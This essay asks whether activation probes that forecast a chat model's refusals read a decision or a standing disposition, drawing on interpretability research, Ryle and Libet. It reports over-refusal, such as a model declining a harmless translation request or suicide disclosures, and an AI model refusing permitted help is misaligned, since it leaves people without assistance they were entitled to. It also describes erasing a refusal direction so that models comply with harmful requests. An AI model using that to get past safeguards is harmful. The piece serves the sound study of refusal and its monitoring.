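# Does a refusal forecast from a language model's activations read a decision or a standing disposition?

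## Background: forecasting a refusal before the model answers

Chat assistants built on large language models refuse some requests, and researchers can often forecast which ones before the assistant has written a word. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the request, and turn them into a score. Suppose a user types "Translate into French: 'How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?'" *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) gives this as an example of a legitimate task with sensitive content, which models sometimes refuse by mistake. After the model has processed the whole message, but before it produces any output, a probe (a small classifier that takes the activations as input) returns a score of 0.9 for refusal.

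The 0.9 score has several possible explanations. The model may have already made a choice, which the probe has detected. The model's weights may fix a general policy on requests about toxic gases, and the score may reflect how that policy applies to this one. Or the probe may be responding to little more than the word "chlorine". Because all of these could produce the same score, and because "decision" has several competing senses, a good forecast doesn't establish what the probe is reading.

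The question matters in practice because developers are starting to act on such scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed at Google DeepMind to help stop people misusing the company's models. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation, because they reuse activations the monitored model has already computed. A forecast can also save the computation needed to write out a stock refusal. Refusals can do harm too. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) reports that one small model, Phi-4-mini, declined or failed to engage with 21% to 28% of social-media posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A developer might want to step in before such a response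 goes out, but the right step depends on what the score reflects. If it reflects a word in the request, rewording the request may change the score without changing the response. A score that reflects a policy also gives the developer information about requests that nobody has sent yet.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, x(i, l) would be the activation vector of token i as it enters layer l. Each layer adds two things to it:

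x′(i, l) = x(i, l) + Attention(x(1, l), …, x(i, l))

x(i, l+1) = x′(i, l) + MLP(x′(i, l))

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on one token at a time. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector. Including the starting vector, each token has nearly 60,000 numbers that a probe could use.

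Attention at token i draws only on tokens 1 to i, so within the prompt, only the activations at the last token can reflect the entire request. This is the main reason for taking the readout there. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives two more reasons: the final activations at that token are a single linear step from the scores for the first output token, and no generated text has yet influenced those activations.

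In a chat model, this last token usually comes from the chat template, a fixed frame that the software wraps around each message to mark who is speaking. In an example from *COSMIC* (2025), the user's question is followed by formatting markers and the label "assistant:", after which the model's response begins. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, estimated that activations at the template token where the model takes over vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four open models, against more than 33 at positions inside the text in the three models compared. Still, the choice of position is partly convention. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which forecasts whether a model will succeed at a task, fits a separate probe for every combination of layer and end-of-prompt position and then selects one.

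### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe for refusal, a researcher runs the model on several hundred requests, saves the activation vector h at the chosen layer and position, lets the model respond, and labels each response as a refusal or not. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p̂ = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until the probe gives high scores to requests with one label and low scores to the rest. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.9 means that w · h + b is about 2.2.

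Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. A probe trained to separate the refusals from the wrong answers reached an AUROC of 0.944, which means that it would score a randomly chosen refused question above a randomly chosen wrongly answered one about 94% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

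What a probe predicts depends on its labels as much as its formula. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, train probes of exactly this form on whether the request is harmful, not on whether the model refused it. Such a probe forecasts refusal only to the extent that the model refuses harmful requests and answers the rest. The chlorine translation is a case where the harmfulness label can differ from whether the model refuses.

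AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would turn 0.9 into 0.81 but leave the AUROC unchanged. Treating 0.9 as a 90% chance of refusal requires calibrating the probe by checking, on fresh requests, how often the model refuses when the score is near 0.9. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. Methods with similar AUROCs can also perform quite differently in use. In the harm-detection tests in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), two methods had average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975, but with false alarms held to 1% of benign prompts, the first caught 80% of the harmful ones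 and the second 71%.

Llorente-Saguer also fitted two directions for harmful intent to activations from the same layer, one using the tokens of the request and the other using the last token of the prompt. The directions lay about 73 degrees apart, but each still separated harmful from benign prompts well when applied to the other's activations. So a successful probe hasn't necessarily found the only place where the model represents harm, or the signal that the model goes on to use.

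### From activations to a response

The model turns its final activations at the last token into a score z(v) for every token v in its vocabulary, about 152,000 of them in Qwen3-1.7B. It converts the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = e^(z(v)/T) / Σ e^(z(u)/T), summing over all tokens u

It then draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Whoever runs the model chooses T, the temperature. Suppose only "Sorry" and "Sure" had any real chance of coming first, and the score for "Sorry" was one point higher. The model would open with "Sorry" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score.

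Under sampling, a model can refuse a request on one run and answer the identical request on the next. Its propensity p(x) is the probability that it refuses request x, with weights and settings fixed. Measured refusals vary even under greedy decoding (temperature 0), which should make every propensity 0 or 1. Using five random seeds at each temperature, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 5% to 12% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance at temperature 0, depending on the model, and 12% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of the variation at temperature 0 probably comes from hardware rounding and some from the automated judge that labelled the responses.

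Even a perfectly calibrated refusal forecast of 0.9 is ambiguous. The model might always refuse 90% of the requests with that score and never refuse the rest, or it might refuse each request on 90% of runs. Kazei's experiment used greedy decoding with one response per question, which is a reasonable way to get clean labels but cannot distinguish these cases.

Many refusals open with a stock phrase, and the first-token probabilities alone carry a lot of information. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) used them to sort some 3,000 chats into refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation, with over 99% accuracy in three small models. However, they labelled chats by type, so a chat ending in a prompt from a collection of harmful requests counted as a refusal whatever the model wrote. The result therefore shows mainly that the probabilities separate kinds of request. A smaller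 demonstration in the paper is more informative, because a request for a Black Forest cake recipe moved towards the refusal group once the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) forbade the recipe.

Before responding, reasoning models write a trace, often a long one, in which they work through the request. A readout at the end of the prompt therefore has to forecast across the whole trace. Kainan and Zychlinski avoided this by inserting an empty trace, which tests what the model would say if it did not think first. Weng and colleagues followed the trace itself in six Qwen models, measuring how much more the MLPs shift probability towards refusal words on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The difference stayed small a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the trace, then jumped just before the response began. The measure tracks the words a model is about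 to write, and in the middle of a trace the model is not about to write the opening of a refusal, so the late jump does not show that the model commits to refusing only at that point. It does seem clear that traces can affect whether a model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson found that the reasoning of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, could lead it to refuse or not to refuse.

### The refusal direction

Much of the current work goes back to the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at a given layer and template token, and subtracted one average from the other. They called the resulting vector the refusal direction. Erasing it from the activations made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones (a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying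 that yoga could be dangerous). This held in 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. A refusal direction can also forecast refusals. Goel and colleagues built one without using any material on suicide and measured how far the activations at the final prompt token pointed along it when a model processed a distress disclosure. The measurement predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

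Later work revised the single-direction account. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole families of directions can mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues showed that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found that the direction also varies with the type of refusal. They computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Typical pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Pushing the activations along any of them raised refusal rates in much the same way, though the style of the refusals differed.

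Some of this variety may come from the prompts, since questions about hate speech and incomplete questions differ in much more than the reason for refusing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for that with 213 matched sets of prompts on shared topics and templates. Directions for "I don't know" refusals and for safety refusals were closer here, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, and the differences between them became pronounced only in the last layers. But while probes trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge cases with 80% to 86% accuracy, probes trained on knowledge refusals classified the safety cases with only 58% to 63% accuracy.

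Mistaken refusals, such as a possible refusal of the chlorine translation, are different again. Maskey and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the over-refusal direction varies by task, with separate directions for translation and sentiment analysis. They also found that the average over-refusal direction has a cosine of only about 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. A probe trained on plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts may therefore have little information for forecasting refusals in borderline cases, where a forecast would be most useful.

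### Newcomb's problem

A well-known puzzle in philosophy also involves a forecast that someone acts on before the other party has chosen. Robert Nozick published it in 1969, having learned it from the physicist William Newcomb. In the standard version, a person may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it forecast that the person would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the person would take both. Someone who takes only the closed box therefore gets $1,000,000 or nothing, and someone who takes both gets $1,001,000 or $1,000, depending on the forecast. The person knows all of this when choosing, and philosophers disagree about what the person should do. Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, tells a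 slightly altered version in pounds, where the predictor works from a brain scan taken several years before and is right about 60% of the time. A situation is Newcomb-like if someone acts on a prediction of an agent's choice before the agent chooses, and the agent's payoff depends on that prediction.

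## Saying what would count as a decision and what as a disposition

### Dispositions and occurrences

People make two kinds of statement about a chat model's refusals. "It refuses questions about toxic gases" describes how the model generally behaves, while "it refused my question about chlorine" reports a single event. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew this distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In one of his examples, a man can be a cigarette-smoker without smoking right now, but not if he never smokes. Being a smoker is a disposition, while smoking a cigarette is an occurrence, or episode.

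Ryle called a statement about a disposition an "inference-ticket" because it entitles people to infer one fact from another. Anyone who knows that John Doe knows French can infer that he will understand a French telegram, without learning anything about what is going on in his head. Such statements contain an open "if". To call a lump of sugar soluble is to say that it would dissolve if it were put in any water at any time, which is true even while it sits in a dry bowl.

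Ryle thought that people often mistake a disposition for a hidden occurrence. Solicitors draft wills, defend clients and witness signatures, but nobody ever sees one just "solicitoring", so a confused observer might conclude that they do it in secret. The same mistake is easy to make with a probe. A model can reliably refuse requests about toxic gases without performing an inner act of refusing each time, so a probe score that rises on those requests does not by itself show that such an act occurred.

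Some dispositions, such as being a cigarette-smoker, predict roughly one kind of behaviour, while others, such as being greedy, predict a wide range. A model that is cautious about toxic gases may decline, answer half the question, add a warning or ask what the information is for, and a probe trained on refusal labels targets only declining. Ryle also separated tendencies from capacities. If a dog tends to howl at the moon, we can expect it to howl, but if it merely can howl, we just can't count on it to stay silent. In these terms, a model that refuses a request on 90% of runs has a tendency to refuse it, while one that refuses on 2% of runs has only the capacity.

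Dispositions can also be temporary, since a man can be a cigarette-smoker for a year. The model started to move towards refusing a Black Forest cake recipe once its system prompt forbade it. This tendency was a temporary disposition that would last as long as the system prompt did. The model's standing disposition had not changed, because its weights, which already fixed how it would respond under every system prompt, were the same.

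Ryle's account fits language models less well in one respect. He objected to hidden causes behind dispositions, partly because people can know that a wire conducts electricity without first discovering any hidden process in it. But researchers can inspect a language model's weights, which do fix how it would respond. The weights also make the disposition exact. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Daniel Dennett notes that Ryle declined to define vanity or wit in terms of inputs and outputs, although the law requires a bank to spell out its dispositions towards a depositor. A model's disposition to refuse is closer to the bank's, because every prompt has a definite probability of refusal for fixed weights and settings, even if nobody could list all the probabilities.

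### Deciding, intending and having a policy

A decision is an occurrence on most accounts, but philosophers disagree about what kind. Alfred Mele, in a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), takes deciding to do something to be a momentary action of forming an intention to do it. The deliberation that comes before is a separate process, and the intention does not exist until the moment of decision. It may concern what to do now, like Mele's intention to click a "save" button, or what to do later, like his intention to fly to Brussels in three days. If a reasoning model could decide at the end of the prompt to refuse once it had finished its trace, that would be an intention about later, and the model might still abandon it. (Gregory Kavka's thought experiment about a machine that scans people for intentions depends on the same gap between intending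 and doing.)

*Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd, 2014) argues that deciding is something an agent does, but also sets out the opposing case. Before deciding, an agent usually intends only to decide what to do. That intention leaves every option open, so it is hard to see what could guide the agent towards one of them at the moment of choice. Galen Strawson therefore treats most decisions as a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu suggests that agents control their deliberation but that the decision is its automatic end. Shepherd replies that skilled deliberation and attention give agents the control they seem to lack.

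An end-of-prompt readout cannot contribute much to this argument, because nothing in its 2,048 numbers indicates whether an event is active or passive. It is safer to use a less demanding definition that both sides could accept, in which a decision is an event within a run that settles a previously open outcome.

*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) uses "policy" in the more demanding of its two senses, to mean a general intention or personal rule. Bratman's example is a diner who wants to work in the evening and resolves to have only one glass of wine with dinner. When a second glass is on offer, it seems worth having just this once. Such a policy is stable, meaning that it resists reconsideration, so it can lead the diner to decline the second glass even on evenings when a fresh comparison of the options would favour drinking it.

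Machine-learning researchers use "policy" for any function from situations to probabilities of actions. Every model has a policy in this sense, including one that refuses at random. To have a policy on toxic gases in Bratman's sense, a model would need a general state that it brings to every request about them and that persists even when a particular request makes answering attractive. Whether chat models have anything like this is an empirical question. A rule that came from a model's developer could still be a disposition, since Ryle's examples of tendencies include codes that other people have instilled as well as policies that people impose on themselves. A chat model's refusals look more like instilled codes, since they come largely from its developer's training.

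### Four things a readout might track

Suppose again that a probe returns 0.9 on the request to translate the chlorine question into French. The score might track a feature of the request, such as whether it names a poison or looks harmful. Such a feature belongs to the text, so a different model could detect it, and perhaps so could a program that only counted words.

The score might instead track p(x), the model's propensity to refuse this exact request. Two models given the same text can have very different propensities.

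The standing disposition is the entire function p, which maps every possible prompt to a propensity. The propensity on one prompt is a single value of that function, like the price of one loaf on a baker's price list. The baker may have set every price by a rule, such as cost plus a fifth, and someone who knew the rule could work out the price of a cake. But the price of one loaf does not reveal the rule, or even whether there is one. Similarly, a readout could find the propensity on a single request without finding anything general. If the model has a general rule about toxic gases and the activations contain a trace of it, the same trace should appear on other requests to which the rule applies.

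Finally, the score might track an event that has already settled the outcome. Refusal would then be almost certain by the end of the prompt, but not earlier.

These can go together in a single model, as harmfulness and propensity do when a model refuses because it has detected harm.

### What the end of the prompt leaves open

A short argument limits what any end-of-prompt readout could have found. Let θ stand for the model's weights, x for the full prompt, including any system prompt, and s for the random seed, which fixes all the random draws that the sampler makes. With the sampling settings held constant, the response y is a function of these three:

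y = f(θ, x, s)

The activations at the end of the prompt, h, depend on only two of them:

h = g(θ, x)

The seed is missing from the second equation because the sampler makes its first draw only after the model has computed h. Now let R be 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 otherwise. Since the seed has no connection with the request,

P(R = 1 | x, h) = P(R = 1 | x) = p(x)

Someone who already knew the model's propensity to refuse a request would therefore gain nothing from seeing the activations. In practice nobody knows it in advance, so the activations are useful for estimating it quickly.

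If a readout gives the forecast r for a request, its average squared error over many runs of that request is

(r − p(x))² + p(x)(1 − p(x))

A better probe can shrink the first term to zero, but it cannot reduce the second, which comes from the seed. The second term is 0.25 for a request that the model refuses half the time, 0.09 for one that it refuses 90% of the time, and zero for one that it always or never refuses.

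Suppose a researcher runs the chlorine request 100 times and the model refuses 90 times. Apart from rounding errors, the activations at the end of the prompt are the same every time, and so is the score. The score can't be used to distinguish the 90 refusals from the ten runs in which the model translated the question, so the AUROC for this request alone would be exactly 0.5. A high AUROC, such as the 0.944 in Kazei's experiment, therefore reflects differences between requests.

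The activations can, however, contain all the information needed to determine the propensity. Each new token of the response can draw on the activations of all the prompt's tokens at every layer. Those activations contain everything about the prompt that will affect the response, so anyone who saved them all and sampled many responses from them could measure p(x) as precisely as they liked. A probe that takes one vector from one layer uses only part of this information, which may or may not be enough.

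#### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding removes the seed from the first equation, so in exact arithmetic every propensity is 0 or 1. A decision to refuse and a propensity of 1 would then both produce a refusal on every run, so repeating the request cannot show which of them the probe has found. The same is true under sampling for any request whose propensity is 0 or 1.

It is also unclear what the decision would have settled in such cases. The outcome may have been open when the model had processed only the words "Translate into French", but the user's next words settled it. Once the request is complete, the weights and the request together determine the response before the model computes anything from them.

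Temperature gives another reason to doubt that a model under greedy decoding has decided by the end of the prompt. In the earlier example, a one-point lead over "Sure" made "Sorry" the opening word on 73% of runs at temperature 1, and it would do so on every run under greedy decoding. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in both cases, because temperature affects only what happens next. If they contain a decision in the greedy case, they also contain it at temperature 1, where the model opens with "Sure" on more than a quarter of runs. It seems better to say that the activations give "Sorry" a one-point lead, and that the operator's settings determine how often that lead makes it the opening word.

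#### Rounding errors

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the total of a long list of numbers can depend slightly on the order of addition. That order can differ between runs, so a model's response can also differ, even at temperature 0.

Rounding errors are a small exception to the argument above. Errors that arise while the model processes the prompt can change h. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are almost tied, such an error might put one ahead of the other, and a readout from the final layer could pick up which. The researcher would have to record the activations during the run that produced the response, since a separate pass over the prompt might round differently. The readout can't pick up errors that arise later, just as it can't pick up the seed. Even when a readout picks up the effect of a rounding error that changed the outcome, few people would call the error a decision.

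### Rival accounts of when a model decides

A chat model computes the odds of a stock refusal's first word from its activations at the end of the prompt. If its propensity to refuse a request is close to 1, it is reasonable to say that the model has decided by then, though one could object to the word "decided". For other requests, the model has produced only odds by that point, and the first token has yet to be drawn. Suppose that the model opens with "Sorry" 73% of the time and "Sure" 27% of the time, and that it goes on to refuse in 99% of the runs that open with "Sorry" and 2% of those that open with "Sure". Its propensity at the end of the prompt is 0.73 × 0.99 + 0.27 × 0.02, or about 0.73. One token later, the probability of refusal is either 0.99 or 0.02, so the readout comes just before the draw that settles whether the model refuses.

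Other openings settle much less about whether the model will refuse. A response that starts "I'm sorry to hear that" may still help, and one that starts with "Chlorine" could become an answer or a refusal. With a reasoning model, the likely outcome may change more than once during the trace.

Some people will say that applying a policy to a request is deciding. A judge who applies a clear statute decides the case, even if every lawyer could have forecast the ruling. Decision theory offers some support for this view. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whose work Shepherd discusses, represent what an agent is disposed to choose as a function from the available options to a choice, and the agent's reasons determine that function. Many philosophers also hold that free will is compatible with determinism. As Mele remarks, every process in a deterministic universe passes its point of no return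 very early, so these philosophers cannot require a decision to be open until the last moment.

This view is coherent, but it makes decisions very common. A spam filter applies a policy to each message. If that is enough for deciding, then finding that a probe has read a decision only means that it has read the result of a computation, which nobody doubted. Models that reason before they respond add a complication. Shepherd points out that deliberation can change which reasons move an agent, and therefore the function from options to choices. The policy at the end of the prompt might therefore give a different answer from the one the model reaches after a long reasoning trace.

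The opposite extreme holds that there is only a distribution and a sample. The network computes probabilities, the sampler draws tokens, and there is no further event of deciding. This seems right as a description of the machinery, but moments within a run can still differ. Let p(x, t) be the probability of refusal given the prompt and the first t tokens of output. At t = 0 this is the propensity, and by the end of the run it is 0 or 1. The average of its possible values after the next token, weighted by their chances, always equals its present value, just as 0.99 and 0.02 averaged out to 0.73 above. Within a single run, though, the probability can jump at one word or rise gradually over hundreds of tokens, and someone who dislikes the word "decision" can still record which of these happened.

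On a more cautious view, decoding an outcome from internal activity never shows on its own that a decision has taken place. The best support for this view comes from experiments on people.

### The precedent in neuroscience

In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they wished and to report, using a fast clock, when they first became aware of intending to. A slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people dated their awareness to only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain had started the action before the person knew. In *Free Will and Neuroscience*, Lavazza (2016) describes how this led many scientists to call free will an illusion.

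In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation. In their model, a running total x changes at each small time step Δt by

Δx = I·Δt − k·x·Δt + noise

Here I is a constant push from having been told to move at some point, and k sets how fast x leaks away. The decision comes when x crosses a threshold, shortly before the movement. Aligning many trials at the crossing and averaging the activity before it produces a gradual slope like the readiness potential, even though nobody was committed to moving during the early part of the slope. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, caution that the evidence for the noise is indirect and that the constant push is the larger input. They also show that a model without noise during the build-up can explain the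 data about as well.

*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment on this question in which ten people played a game against a computer. Players won a point if they pressed a floor button while a light was green, and lost one if they pressed it after the light had turned red. The computer monitored their brain activity and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. Players could cancel the movement if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began, even though the potential began more than a second before the movement. Some apparent cancellations may have been false alarms by the detector, but an independent sign of motor preparation suggests that at least some were real.

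As Mele explains, Libet's main experiment could not have detected a readiness potential that led to no movement, because muscle activity triggered the recording. Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller later asked people to tap a key after about half the tones they heard, and found that brain activity before the tone did not differ between trials with a tap and trials without one.

*Predict or classify* (Rusconi and Valleriani, 2016) demonstrated the problem with a simulated walker moving at random between two walls. Each wall has a button that lights a lamp, but the buttons work only at rare, random moments. Looking back from each flash, a classifier could distinguish left flashes from right ones long before they happened, because the walker had usually been on the side where the lamp later flashed. Yet by design, the walker's movements held no information about which lamp would flash.

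Selection can also mislead in subtler ways. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) interrupted people with a tone and asked whether they had been preparing to move. The answers were unrelated to the readiness potential before the tone. A relation seemed to appear only when the analysis included trials in which people had moved because it was too late to stop.

The corresponding mistake with a language model would be to collect only refusals, find high scores at the end of their prompts, and infer that a high score means the model has decided to refuse. The data also need to include high-scoring requests that the model answered. Accurate prediction would not remove the problem. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues predicted which of two buttons people would press, several seconds ahead, with about 60% accuracy. Mele suggests that they had detected a slight bias towards one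 button, and that even a far more accurate method might detect causes of a later decision.

The analogy has limits. Libet's participants were picking arbitrarily among equally good moments, and according to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, recent experiments seem to find no readiness potential before more deliberate choices. A refusal, by contrast, usually depends at least partly on the content of the request. Researchers can also restore a language model's exact state at the end of a prompt and continue the run from there hundreds of times, which they can't do with a brain.

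### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Two researchers might agree on the model's propensity to refuse each request, and on how the probability of refusal changes token by token in every run, yet disagree about whether the model decides anything. One might count applying a policy as deciding, while the other might think a decision requires an outcome that is still open. They disagree about the meaning of "decision". Whether a random draw that settles the outcome is the model's own decision is also mostly a question of definition, because the draw comes from ordinary software outside the network, and the answer depends on whether that software counts as part of the model.

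Other disagreements are about facts, and the readings of the 0.9 score make different predictions about them:

| Observation | One possible result | Another possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare requests that look equally harmful but have different refusal rates | The scores are equal, which suggests a feature of the request | The scores follow the refusal rates, which suggests the propensity |
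| Keep the user's request and change the system prompt so that the refusal rate changes | The score stays the same, which suggests a feature of the request | The score moves with the rate, which suggests the propensity |
| Run one request many times with different seeds | The responses differ, so the outcome was still open at the end of the prompt | The responses agree, which fits an earlier decision but also fits a propensity near 0 or 1 with no such event |
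| Use the same readout on new topics and in new contexts | The scores no longer match the refusal rates, so the readout had found something local | The scores still match, which is some evidence of a general disposition |

None of these results is decisive alone. A score that follows refusal rates might be tracking a subtler feature of the request, such as a style of wording that happens to go with refusal in the test set. A readout that works on new topics might be detecting a general rule or many separate habits that produce the same output. Altering the activations and checking whether the response changes can help with both problems, because changing something that merely correlates with refusal should not affect the response.

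When the model always refuses a request, even that test can show only that the response depends on a particular state inside the model, not that the outcome was open until that state arose. The weights and the request already determined the refusal. The case for calling a response a decision is stronger when identical requests lead to different responses. Running each request repeatedly and counting the refusals is enough to find these cases.

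## Measuring how much the request already fixes

Before interpreting a readout, a researcher should repeat each request unchanged and measure how often the model refuses it. The researcher should then check whether a predictor without access to the model's activations could have made the same forecasts.

### Running the same request many times

If a model refuses k out of n runs of a request, the obvious estimate of its propensity to refuse, p, is k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.11 with 20 runs and 0.05 with 100. Rare outcomes need more care, because five refusals in five runs are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a model that answers the request up to 45% of the time. Twenty-five refusals in a row lower that limit to about 11%.

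*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) samples five responses to each of 313 StrongREJECT prompts, then 20 more. It counts a failure as hidden if none of the first five responses shows it but at least one of the next 20 does. A request that the model wrongly answers on 5% of runs has a 77% chance of producing no failure in the first five responses, and about a 50% chance of meeting the full definition. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), estimated failure rates also started near zero and settled only after a moderate number of samples.

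A propensity to refuse is specific to the exact settings, so the system prompt, temperature and length limit have to stay the same across runs. Results still vary when these are fixed, and reasoning models add variation by writing a new trace each time. *The Instability of Safety* reports flip rates of 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and 12% to 24% at temperature 1. It tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

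The rates count a change from a refusal to a hedged partial answer as a flip, so they depend on how partial answers are labelled. A researcher therefore has to define refusal before estimating how often it occurs. With all temperatures pooled, 24.9% of prompts flipped under the three-way labels, 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

Some flips come from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical greedy responses to 154 of the prompts, and the judge still labelled nine of those sets inconsistently, so at least 9 of the model's 81 flips at temperature 0 were judge errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 such sets. If a judge mislabels a fraction e of responses in both directions, the measured refusal rate is

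p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If e is 0.03, a request that the model always refuses would appear to have a propensity of 0.97. Judging identical responses only once removes part of the problem, and a majority vote among several judges should reduce it further.

Most of the other variation at temperature 0 comes from rounding errors, which can differ between runs because servers process requests in changing batches. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical from one run to the next, but the refusal verdict changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

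Unstable requests also cluster by topic. *The Instability of Safety* ran each request 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B and counted it as unstable if fewer than 80% of the runs got the same label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. A test set without copyright requests would make the same model look far more predictable. The runs mix four temperatures, so they don't measure a propensity at any one setting.

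#### Greedy refusals under repeated sampling

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models that refuse a prompt under greedy decoding still refuse it under sampling. They collected one greedy response to each of 2,650 prompts from seven models, used a panel of three judge models to identify the refusals, and then drew ten samples per prompt at each of three temperatures.

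At temperature 2, which is well above normal settings, sampling preserved 91.9% of the greedy refusals on average, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across combinations of model and dataset. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts it refused greedily had at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten samples. These prompts are not necessarily borderline, because a request with a refusal propensity of 0.95 would produce at least one non-refusal in ten samples about 40% of the time.

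When Llama-3.1-8B was sampled at temperature 1, 98.5% to 99.7% of its greedy refusals remained refusals, depending on the dataset. At temperature 2, about 92% did. A readout at the end of the prompt would give the same scores at both temperatures, so it would need to be recalibrated for each.

These results also show that a greedy label omits how often the model refuses a request across sampled runs. Requests with propensities of 0.6 and 0.99 at temperature 1 may both produce a greedy refusal, and greedy labels would then train a probe to treat them the same. Training on the fraction of refusals over several runs keeps the difference, and logistic regression can be fit to fractions as well as to yes-or-no labels.

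### The best score a perfect readout could get

Suppose a researcher has estimated the propensities of 100 requests. The model almost always refuses 45 of them (p = 0.98), almost always answers another 45 (p = 0.02), and refuses the remaining ten half the time. Now imagine a readout that gives the exact propensity for every request. Forecasting a refusal whenever the score is above 0.5 will be right on 98% of runs of the 90 clear requests. On the ten borderline requests, any forecast will be right half the time. Overall accuracy on single runs is

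(90 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.5) / 100 = 93.2%

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is lower for better forecasts. Here it is the average of p(1 − p), the part of the error that comes from the seed:

(90 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 100 ≈ 0.043

No end-of-prompt readout can beat either figure on average over fresh runs, apart from the small exception for rounding errors. The table compares the end-of-prompt readout with two others.

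| Imagined readout | Accuracy | Brier score | Accuracy on the ten borderline requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the exact propensity | 93.2% | 0.043 | 50% |
| Gives only 0.98 or 0.02, choosing at random for borderline requests | 93.2% | 0.066 | 50% |
| Gives the outcome of each run | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The third readout is impossible at the end of the prompt, because the sampler has not drawn any tokens yet. But people tend to mean this readout when they say that a probe has read the model's decision. It would differ most from a reading of propensity on the ten borderline requests, where the first readout does no better than chance.

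Neither an accuracy of 93.2% nor the first readout's AUROC of about 0.975 shows that the readout has detected a decision, although both figures are high. Accuracy doesn't even show that a readout has measured propensity well, because the second readout is as accurate as the first despite being badly wrong about every borderline request. The Brier score does distinguish the two readouts.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the choice of requests. Without the ten borderline ones it would be 98%, and if half the requests were borderline it would be 74%. A probe that is 90% accurate on one set may therefore be worse than one that is 73% accurate on another.

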